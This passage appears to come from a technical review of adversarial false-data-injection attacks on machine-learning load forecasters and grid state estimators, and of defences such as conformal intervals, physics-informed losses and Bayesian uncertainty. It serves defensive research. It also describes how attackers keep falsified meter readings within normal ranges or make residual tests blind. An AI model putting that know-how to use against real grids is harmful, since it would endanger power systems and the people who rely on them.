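Arce and colleagues give a general method for such attacks. The attacker chooses a false distribution $\pi_A(y)$ that the operator should see, and looks for inputs that bring the forecaster's own distribution as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{u'}\ \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid u',\mathcal{D})\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. At each step, the attacker draws a load from $\pi_A$ and moves the inputs in the direction that raises the forecaster's probability for that load. To hide a risk of high demand, for instance, the attacker could choose a narrow distribution around the usual forecast as $\pi_A$.

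The gradient is harder to estimate than in an attack on the average. For each load drawn, it is a ratio: the average gradient of the probabilities that the sampled networks assign to that load, divided by the average of those probabilities. A ratio of two sample averages is biased, even if each average is unbiased. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates made from different numbers of samples. The attack needs more computation than ordinary projected gradient descent, but the attacker has plenty of time when the forecaster runs once an hour.

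An attacker may also be able to distort a forecast without changing the target's own data. In *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2023) studied probabilistic models that forecast several related series at once, and found that changing the past values of a few other series was enough to harm the forecast of the target series. Similarly, in a model that forecasts several grid zones jointly, false readings from one zone could distort the forecast for its neighbour. NYISO forecasts each zone separately, which would limit this, although zones that share a weather feed would still share its errors.

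### Intervals that allow for an attack

Conformal prediction produces intervals without relying on a posterior. The usual version takes three steps:

1. Fit any forecaster to one part of the data.
2. Measure its absolute errors on $n$ cases held back from training.
3. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the error ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the smallest, and use it as the half-width of every interval.

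With 99 held-back cases and a target of 90 per cent, the half-width is the 90th smallest error, say 250 MW. The guarantee holds for any forecaster and any distribution of errors if new cases are exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Load data may not fully meet this condition even without an attacker, because demand changes with the seasons, and an attack violates it.

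Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, examine what happens if the operator attacks the held-back cases too before measuring the errors. In the load forecaster with 24 temperatures, the worst one-degree attack adds 120 MW to every error, which raises the half-width to 370 MW. The intervals then keep their 90 per cent coverage against any attack of up to one degree, but they are 48 per cent wider every day, even when there is no attack.

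Qian and Xing found that coverage changes monotonically with the strength of the attack used in calibration, so the operator can tune coverage by choosing that strength. A suitable choice keeps coverage close to the target across a range of actual attack strengths. Adversarial training of the forecaster narrowed the intervals, which is consistent with the example, where a forecaster that an attack can move by only 96 MW needs a half-width of 346 MW. But the operator still has to guess how strong a real attack would be, and widening the interval doesn't correct the forecast at its centre.

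*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews other ways to keep the coverage guarantee. One combines conformal prediction with randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input. Another uses network verification, similar to the exact search with mixed-integer programs, to bound what an attack can do. According to the review, these methods either give intervals that are too wide or fail when the type or size of the attack changes. Both conformal studies propose general methods and do not address problems specific to load forecasting.

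Liu, Park and colleagues also adapted randomised smoothing to forecasts of several series and tried a form of adversarial training. Smoothing works best where a neural network's forecast rises and falls sharply between nearly identical inputs. It does not change a linear response, so if the load forecast rises by 5 MW per degree, it still does after smoothing with noise that averages to zero, and the 120 MW attack works as before.

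Even a probabilistic forecast is inaccurate when its inputs are badly wrong. *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), which covers deterministic and probabilistic models, concludes that none of them forecasts accurately under very strong attacks.

### Averaging over the true inputs

Bayesian forecasters usually treat the weights as uncertain and the inputs as known. Arce and colleagues, besides the adversarial training they tested on heating loads, describe a defence that treats the inputs as uncertain too. The operator trains the forecaster normally and specifies how an attacker might turn a true input $u$ into the received input $u'$. Past inputs $u_n$ then serve as candidates for the true one:

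$$p(y\mid u',\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{sn}\,p(y\mid u_n,\theta_s), \qquad w_{sn} = \frac{p(u'\mid u_n,\theta_s)}{\sum_k p(u'\mid u_k,\theta_s)}.$$

A past input gets a large weight if an attack could easily have turned it into the input received. Suppose the records contain 60 afternoons at 26°C, 30 at 28°C and 10 at 30°C. The operator assumes that an attacker adds nothing half of the time, two degrees a quarter of the time and four degrees a quarter of the time. If the weather feed gives 30°C, the weights are 55 per cent for 26°C, 27 per cent for 28°C and 18 per cent for 30°C, and the expected true temperature is 27.3°C. If demand rises by 100 MW per degree, the forecast is about 270 MW lower than it would be if the operator had trusted the feed.

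This undoes roughly two thirds of a four-degree attack. But on an afternoon that really reaches 30°C, it leaves the forecast about 270 MW too low, just when demand is highest. The result depends heavily on how likely the operator thinks an attack is, and there is almost no evidence in the records of operating grids on which to base that estimate.

A second version also gives more influence to the sampled networks that better explain the received input. Arce and colleagues point out that both versions have to keep the whole training set available and search it for every forecast. Both also need the probability that an attack would produce a given input, and there is no formula for this probability when the attack takes many small steps. Arce and colleagues therefore turned to defences that do the heavy computation during training.

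## Experiments with physics and uncertainty in learned state estimators

State estimation has an advantage over load forecasting because the power-flow equations relate its inputs to its outputs. Engineers can use these equations to simulate realistic training data, or add them to the training loss so that the network learns to satisfy them. Researchers have proposed both methods as protection against false readings.

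### A prior over grid states

Mestav, Luengo-Rozas and Tong (2018), in *Bayesian State Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems via Deep Learning*, designed an estimator for feeders with too few live meters to determine the state. They build it in four steps:

1. Use past smart-meter data to fit a probability distribution to the net power at each bus.
2. Draw random values from these distributions and solve the power-flow equations for the resulting state.
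3. Calculate what the live meters would show in that state, and add random meter error.
4. Train a neural network on many such pairs to estimate the state from the readings with the smallest mean squared error.

The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average state given the readings, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$. This makes the method Bayesian, with a probability distribution over grid states, but the network itself has one fixed set of weights, as in ordinary training. It gives no measure of epistemic uncertainty, and an attacker can follow its gradient like that of any other learned estimator.

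The first step needs a conversion, because the state changes much faster than smart meters record it. Suppose a home's hourly use has a standard deviation of 0.6 kWh. The standard deviation for each five-minute interval would be 0.17 kWh if the intervals were independent, or 0.05 kWh if all twelve rose and fell together. Mestav and colleagues use a time-series model to estimate where the real value lies between these extremes.

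Their main test used an 85-bus network with current meters on a fifth of its branches and a power meter where the network joins the main grid. They learned the distributions from 82 households in the summer of 2015 and tested on data from the same months of 2016. The typical error was 0.0025 per unit, compared with 0.024 for least squares with pseudo-measurements. Each estimate took 0.16 milliseconds instead of 22.5 seconds.

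On a 3,120-bus model of the Polish grid, the estimator's mean squared error was about 35 times as large on test data as on training data. The test data came from a different distribution of loads, so part of this gap probably comes from the method's dependence on its prior. Mestav and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimator adapts poorly when a line or generator goes out of service.

### Filtering improbable readings

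The simulated readings also give each meter a normal range. Before state estimation, a filter compares each reading with its simulated mean and replaces the reading with that mean if they differ by more than 1.96 standard deviations. In one test, 30 per cent of the readings were bad, with ten times the normal spread. The filter caught 84 per cent of them, while a residual test with pseudo-measurements caught about 42 per cent. Filtering reduced the typical error from 0.0095 to 0.0026 per unit, almost the same as with clean data.

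By then the filter had replaced more than a quarter of the readings with averages. The estimates therefore can't have depended much on any one reading, either because the others contained the same information or because the prior largely determined the estimates.

Mestav and colleagues tested only random errors. A well-formed injection is harder to catch, because the filter checks each reading separately and the attacker can keep every one within its normal range. On a feeder like this, the attacker may not need the formula $a = Hc$. If there are fewer readings than unknowns and no reading is redundant, the linear model has a state that fits any set of readings exactly. The residual is then zero, so the residual test cannot detect the attack and only the prior can limit the error.

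How much the prior helps depends on the accuracy of the meters. Take a voltage angle that normally averages 0.06 radians with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 0.005. The best estimate gives the reading a weight of

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.005^2} = 0.94$$

and the prior mean the remaining 0.06. If the true angle is 0.06, an attacker can raise the reading by 0.04 without triggering the filter, and the estimate rises by 0.038. With a meter four times less accurate, the weight would be 0.5 and the same change would raise the estimate by only 0.02. But the estimator would then also miss half of any real change.

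Testing all the readings jointly would be stricter. Loads on a feeder tend to rise and fall together, so one low reading among high ones could look suspicious even if it was within its own range. An attacker could still pass such a test by imitating a state that occurs often.

### Estimators that return a range of states

Later Bayesian methods also estimate how uncertain the state is. In *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching*, Lin, Palensky and Vergara (2026) train a network only on past power use at the substations. To estimate a state, the network gradually turns random noise into plausible power values for each substation. At every step, a correction uses the known power-flow equations to move these values towards the live readings. Repeating this with new noise gives a range of possible states, all of which satisfy the equations.

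Because the network does not have to learn the equations, the operator can change the meters or switch lines without retraining it. On a 33-bus feeder, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true power values in almost 90 per cent of cases. For estimators trained on pairs of readings and states, the figure was only 37 to 78 per cent. Those estimators were overconfident even without an attacker, so an operator could not rely on their stated uncertainty as an alarm.

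Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Bias Learning-Enabled Probabilistic Voltage Estimation with Unknown Uncertainty Modeling of DERs*, drop the assumption that errors in solar forecasts are Gaussian. They describe solar output with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, solve a linear estimation problem for each combination, and use a learned correction for the linear model's error. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) requires the estimate to satisfy power balance exactly at buses with no load or generation. It lists tests with unusual noise, wrong line data, rewired networks and unfamiliar loads. These tests cover unintentional errors rather than attacks, and an attacker can choose false readings that also satisfy power balance.

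### An unrolled solver trained on altered readings

Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *Gauss-Newton Unrolled Neural Networks and Data-driven Priors for Regularized PSSE with Robustness*, trained an estimator on deliberately altered readings. Their starting point is a least-squares problem with an added prior,

$$\min_x \ \|z - h(x)\|^2 + \kappa\,\|x - D(x)\|^2.$$

Here $D$ is a neural network that returns a plausible state close to the one it receives, and $\kappa$ sets how much the prior counts. The Gauss–Newton method solves this in repeated steps of the form

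$$x_{i+1} = A_i z + B_i D(x_i) + b_i,$$

where the matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ and the vector $b_i$ come from the derivatives of $h$. Yang and colleagues "unroll" six of these steps into the layers of one large network, and let training choose $A_i$, $B_i$ and $b_i$ along with the weights of $D$. The result is much faster because it inverts no matrices. It has the structure of the physical calculation, but nothing forces its trained matrices to match the real grid.

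To make the estimator robust, they minimise its average loss under the worst distribution of readings within a fixed distance of the training data. The distance is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution's readings into the other's. If change is measured as squared length, an average limit of 0.0001 lets an attacker move every set of readings by a length of 0.01, or one set in a hundred by 0.1. An ordinary perturbation budget instead sets the same limit for every input.

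Searching over all such distributions is impractical, so Yang and colleagues use an equivalent form with a penalty $\gamma$ in place of the limit:

$$\min_\omega \ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{\zeta}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f_\omega(\zeta), x_t\right) - \gamma\|\zeta - z_t\|^2\right].$$

The altered readings $\zeta$ can be far from the real ones $z_t$ only if the increase in loss outweighs the penalty. If the loss rises by $g$ for each unit of change in a reading, the best change for the attacker is $g/(2\gamma)$, so the attack makes its largest changes to the readings that affect the loss most.

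In practice, Yang and colleagues take only one gradient step from the real readings. The squared penalty has zero slope there, so $\gamma$ has no effect and the step size alone determines how far the readings move. They report $\gamma$ for their test (0.13) but not the step size, so the strength of the attack is unknown.

Yang and colleagues used 1,000 simulated cases on the 118-bus grid, 800 of them for training. Their charts compare the robust estimator with three other networks for one bus over 21 time steps and for 20 buses at one time step. They say their estimator was more robust than the other three, but they give no error figures. They also don't show results for an unrolled network trained without altered readings, so readers can't separate the benefit of the training from that of the design.

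Yang and colleagues tested with the same single-step attack they used in training, and did not check whether the altered readings would pass a residual test. Success against single-step attacks may be weak evidence of robustness, since Arce and colleagues' network, trained against such attacks, did badly under projected gradient descent.

### Physics in the training loss

A physics-informed neural network uses physical equations in its loss. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained one to estimate voltages from the real and reactive power at every bus. Their loss is

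$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\, d + \lambda_p\, p + \lambda_c\, c, \qquad \lambda_d + \lambda_p + \lambda_c = 1.$$

The data term $d$ is the squared error of the estimated voltages, and $c$ is the squared error of quantities the operator already knows, such as regulated generator voltages. The physics term $p$ compares the currents that the estimated voltages imply with the true currents. Currents follow from voltages through $I = YV$, where the matrix $Y$ describes the lines, so the error in the currents is

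$$I_{\text{est}} - I_{\text{true}} = Y\left(V_{\text{est}} - V_{\text{true}}\right).$$

The physics term is therefore a second measure of the voltage error, with different weights. For a line with an admittance of 10 per unit between two buses, the current error is zero if both estimated voltages are 0.01 too high, but 0.2 if one is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low. Training with this term discourages errors that imply false flows between neighbouring buses, but nothing checks the estimates against the equations after training.

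Falas and colleagues simulated an attacker who falsifies both power readings at one bus by 10, then 20, then 30 per cent. The physics-informed network's average error was up to 93 per cent lower than a plain network's on the 14-bus grid and up to 76 per cent lower on the 118-bus grid.

Part of this advantage was present without an attack, since the physics-informed network's error on clean readings was already up to 57 per cent lower on the 14-bus grid and 83 per cent lower on the 118-bus grid. Its relative advantage on the larger grid was therefore no greater under attack. The search for the best settings also favoured it, because Falas and colleagues tried ten settings for each of 66 combinations of the three weights, and only one combination was the plain network. On the 14-bus grid, however, almost any mixture of data with physics or constants beat the plain network, so the extra attempts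 don't explain the whole difference there.

The network probably learned which loads usually go together, which would expose the false readings. If the load at bus 54 normally follows the rest of the grid, the other readings are enough to estimate it. Relying on this pattern would also make the network underestimate a real rise in load at that bus. The equations can't expose the false readings, because the estimator's inputs contain almost no redundancy. The 118-bus grid has 236 readings and 235 unknowns, since one angle serves as the reference, so the equations can be used to check little more than whether total generation covers the load and losses.

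Falas and colleagues also report a lower error than Yang and colleagues for the 118-bus grid (0.0077 against 0.0094). They took the 0.0094 from the earlier publication without rerunning the method, and note that the data and problem set-ups differ.

### Learning how much weight to give the physics

The weights in a physics-informed loss are hard to choose because the terms have different sizes and change at different rates during training. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, the same four researchers use training to set them. The network takes the power readings and returns voltage magnitudes, angles and a cleaned version of the power readings. Two loss terms measure the errors in the magnitudes and angles. Two more compare the cleaned real and reactive power with the power that the estimated voltages imply. These physics terms only test whether the outputs agree with each other,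 so they can be small even when all the outputs are wrong.

Each loss term $\mathcal{L}_m$ has its own trainable number $s_m$, called a log-uncertainty, and the total is

$$\sum_m \left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2s_m}\mathcal{L}_m + s_m\right).$$

Raising $s_m$ reduces the weight $e^{-2s_m}$ on $\mathcal{L}_m$, but the added $s_m$ keeps the weight from falling to zero. For a fixed loss, the sum is smallest when $e^{2s_m} = \mathcal{L}_m$, which gives a weight of $1/\mathcal{L}_m$. A loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 4, and a loss of 0.04 gets a weight of 25. At these weights the sum equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \log \mathcal{L}_m$ plus a constant, so halving a small loss lowers the sum by as much as halving a large one.

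A penalty discourages training from giving the physics terms less weight than the data terms. Let $r$ be the total weight of the physics terms divided by that of the data terms. The loss increases by $\lambda_r(\log r)^2$ only when $r$ is below 1, where $\lambda_r$ is set in advance. The physics terms dominated for about the first 20 rounds of training, and $r$ later settled near 0.38. The penalty was then about $0.94\lambda_r$, so it limited the shift towards the data terms but did not prevent it.

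The log-uncertainties are four numbers that balance the losses during training. They are the same for every input, so an operator can't use them to detect a false reading, and they have no effect on the estimates once training ends. In a Bayesian neural network, by contrast, the spread between sampled networks changes with each set of readings.

The researchers trained the network on 14,822 clean snapshots of the 118-bus grid and then simulated attacks on three zones of 10 to 16 buses. The basic attack looks for the false state furthest from the true one, under these conditions:

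- No power reading changes by more than 75 per cent, with a small minimum allowance for readings near zero.
- The mismatch at each bus between its power reading and the false state stays within 95 per cent of the largest mismatch seen in normal data.
- Flows out of the zone change by no more than about 3 per cent, and the zone's total power by about 0.1 per cent.
- Voltages stay within 5 per cent of nominal.

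The residual-matching attack must also reproduce each bus's original mismatch to within 5 per cent or 0.001, whichever is larger.

The table gives the mean absolute error over voltage magnitudes and angles at all 118 buses. The network with fixed weights used the best constant weights from a search. The one with frozen weights used the final learned weights from the start.

| Attack | Zone | Learned weights | Fixed weights | Frozen weights |
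|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0047 | 0.0067 |
| Basic | 2 | 0.0068 | 0.0081 | 0.0133 |
| Basic | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 | 0.0152 |
| Residual-matching | 1 | 0.0105 | 0.0177 | 0.0161 |
| Residual-matching | 2 | 0.0060 | 0.0194 | 0.0113 |
| Residual-matching | 3 | 0.0038 | 0.0158 | 0.0518 |

Learned weights gave the lowest error in all six cases, an average of 55 per cent lower than with fixed weights and 72 per cent lower than with frozen ones. The 99th-percentile error was also 52 per cent lower than with fixed weights for voltage magnitudes and 43 per cent lower for angles. An older physics-informed network, retrained on the same grid, had average errors of 0.014 under the basic attack and 0.045 under the residual-matching attack, compared with 0.004 and 0.007 for the new network.

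These averages do not show how large the errors were at the attacked buses. Zone 1 has 16 of the 118 buses. If the whole error of 0.0105 came from that zone, the average error there would be 0.078. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* gives no separate errors for the attacked buses or for clean readings, so it is unclear how much of each figure the attack caused. It also does not compare its results with least squares.

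### Attacks that ignore the network

The attacker in these tests knows the electrical model of the grid but makes no use of the neural network. The program looks for readings that fit a distant false state, and the researchers then feed those readings to each network. An adaptive attack would keep the same conditions and maximise the network's own error:

$$\max_{z^a}\ \left\|f_\Theta(z^a) - x^0\right\|,$$

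where $x^0$ is the true state and $z^a$ the falsified readings. The network is differentiable, so an attacker who knew its weights could look for such readings by following its gradient.

The results suggest that the two goals differ. Extra conditions can't help an attacker who maximises the same quantity, yet the residual-matching attack caused 71 per cent more error on average than the basic attack in the network with learned weights. The search may have missed more damaging basic attacks, or the readings that fit the most distant state may not be the ones that most mislead the network. The 75 per cent limit may also not have applied to the residual-matching attack, since the paper states it only for the basic attack.

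The scoring also penalises accurate estimators, because the falsified readings nearly fit a false state and an accurate estimator would return roughly that state. A network scores well only if its output barely responds to the altered readings. An estimator that always returned the average training state would be useless, yet no attack could change its output.

Suppose a load varied between 95 and 105 MW in training, and the network estimates about 105 MW for any higher reading. The error is only 5 MW if an attacker reports 170 MW when the load is 100 MW, but it is 65 MW if the load really rises to 170 MW. The network can't get both cases right if all the current readings are the same. A fair test would therefore include genuine states as unusual as the false ones.

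The 2025 study contains a partial test of this kind. Networks trained on a generator shutdown on the 118-bus grid had to estimate the state after a real load increase of 314 MW. The physics-informed network's error was 28 per cent lower than the plain network's, so physics helped with an unfamiliar but genuine state. But these networks were trained on different data from those in the attack test, so the experiment can't show whether a single network handles both unfamiliar genuine states and attacks.

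### Using earlier readings

An attacker can make the false readings at one moment consistent with each other, but earlier readings give an estimator additional evidence. In *Physics-guided Deep Learning for Time-Series State Estimation Against False Data Injection Attacks*, Wang and Zhou use an LSTM to estimate the present state from a sequence of readings. They use the power-flow equations to calculate the readings that the estimated state would produce, and train the network to make these match the real readings, so they don't need to know the true states for training.

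They tested it on the 14-bus grid with five-minute load data from New York. The attacker could alter five of the 17 real-power readings and used injections of the form $a = Hc$. With 13 unknown angles, five meters are just enough to guarantee that such an injection exists. In one test, the attacker altered readings at 30 random moments in a day. In the other, the attack lasted for 12 consecutive time steps, or one hour.

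| Attack | Least squares, mean error | LSTM, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random moments | 0.0261 | 0.0028 |
| One continuous hour | 0.0046 | 0.0028 |

The LSTM's advantage over least squares fell from about ninefold to less than twofold in the continuous attack. Much of this fall came from least squares doing better, which suggests that the injections in that hour were smaller. The LSTM's error varied more during the continuous attack and was still somewhat high at the first clean reading afterwards, when its memory contained false readings.

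The random attacks also included very large changes. In the printed example, one reading falls from 0.24 to −0.06 per unit, which would be easy to detect by comparison with earlier readings. Wang and Zhou did not test an attacker who changes the readings a little at a time, or one who uses the LSTM's gradient.

### Bayesian networks on related grid tasks

There is no known published test of a Bayesian neural network as a state estimator under evasion attacks. The closest experiments are on classification. In *Adversarially Robust Fault Zone Prediction in Smart Grids With Bayesian Neural Networks*, Efatinasab, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024) trained a Bayesian neural network to identify which zone of a grid contains a fault. It was right in up to 95.8 per cent of cases.

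They also used its uncertainty to detect attacks, and compared two measures. Predictive entropy is the uncertainty of the average prediction $\bar p$. Mutual information subtracts the average uncertainty of the $S$ sampled networks' own predictions $p_s$:

$$\text{MI} = \mathcal{H}(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathcal{H}(p_s), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

If a fault lies on the border between two zones and every sampled network gives each zone a probability of 50 per cent, the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information is zero because the networks all give the same probabilities. If half of the networks instead give one zone a probability of 100 per cent and the other half give the other zone 100 per cent, both measures are 1 bit. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement between the networks, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

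Against attackers with detailed knowledge of the model, detection accuracy was 89.1 per cent with predictive entropy and 98.1 per cent with mutual information. Efatinasab, Susto and Rampazzo (2025), in *Fortifying smart grid stability*, report a similar result for a Bayesian LSTM that predicts whether a simulated grid will remain stable. Detection based on its uncertainty was 99.4 per cent accurate against a modified version of GAN-GRID, an existing attack that queries the model. A separate detector trained on attacked examples reached up to 98.4 per cent.

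These figures are far better than Feng and colleagues' results on images, perhaps because the attacks were different. The abstract of the fault-zone study describes its attacks as white-box, but they may not have been designed to keep the network's uncertainty low, as Feng and colleagues' strongest attack was. The abstract also doesn't report how many of the detection errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms, which have very different consequences for an operator.

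Even a strong result on fault zones might not carry over to state estimation. An attack on a fault-zone classifier has to cross the boundary between two zones, and sampled networks tend to disagree near that boundary. A state estimate has no such boundaries. If the false readings fit an ordinary state, every well-trained network in the sample will return roughly that state, and their agreement will make the false estimate look reliable.
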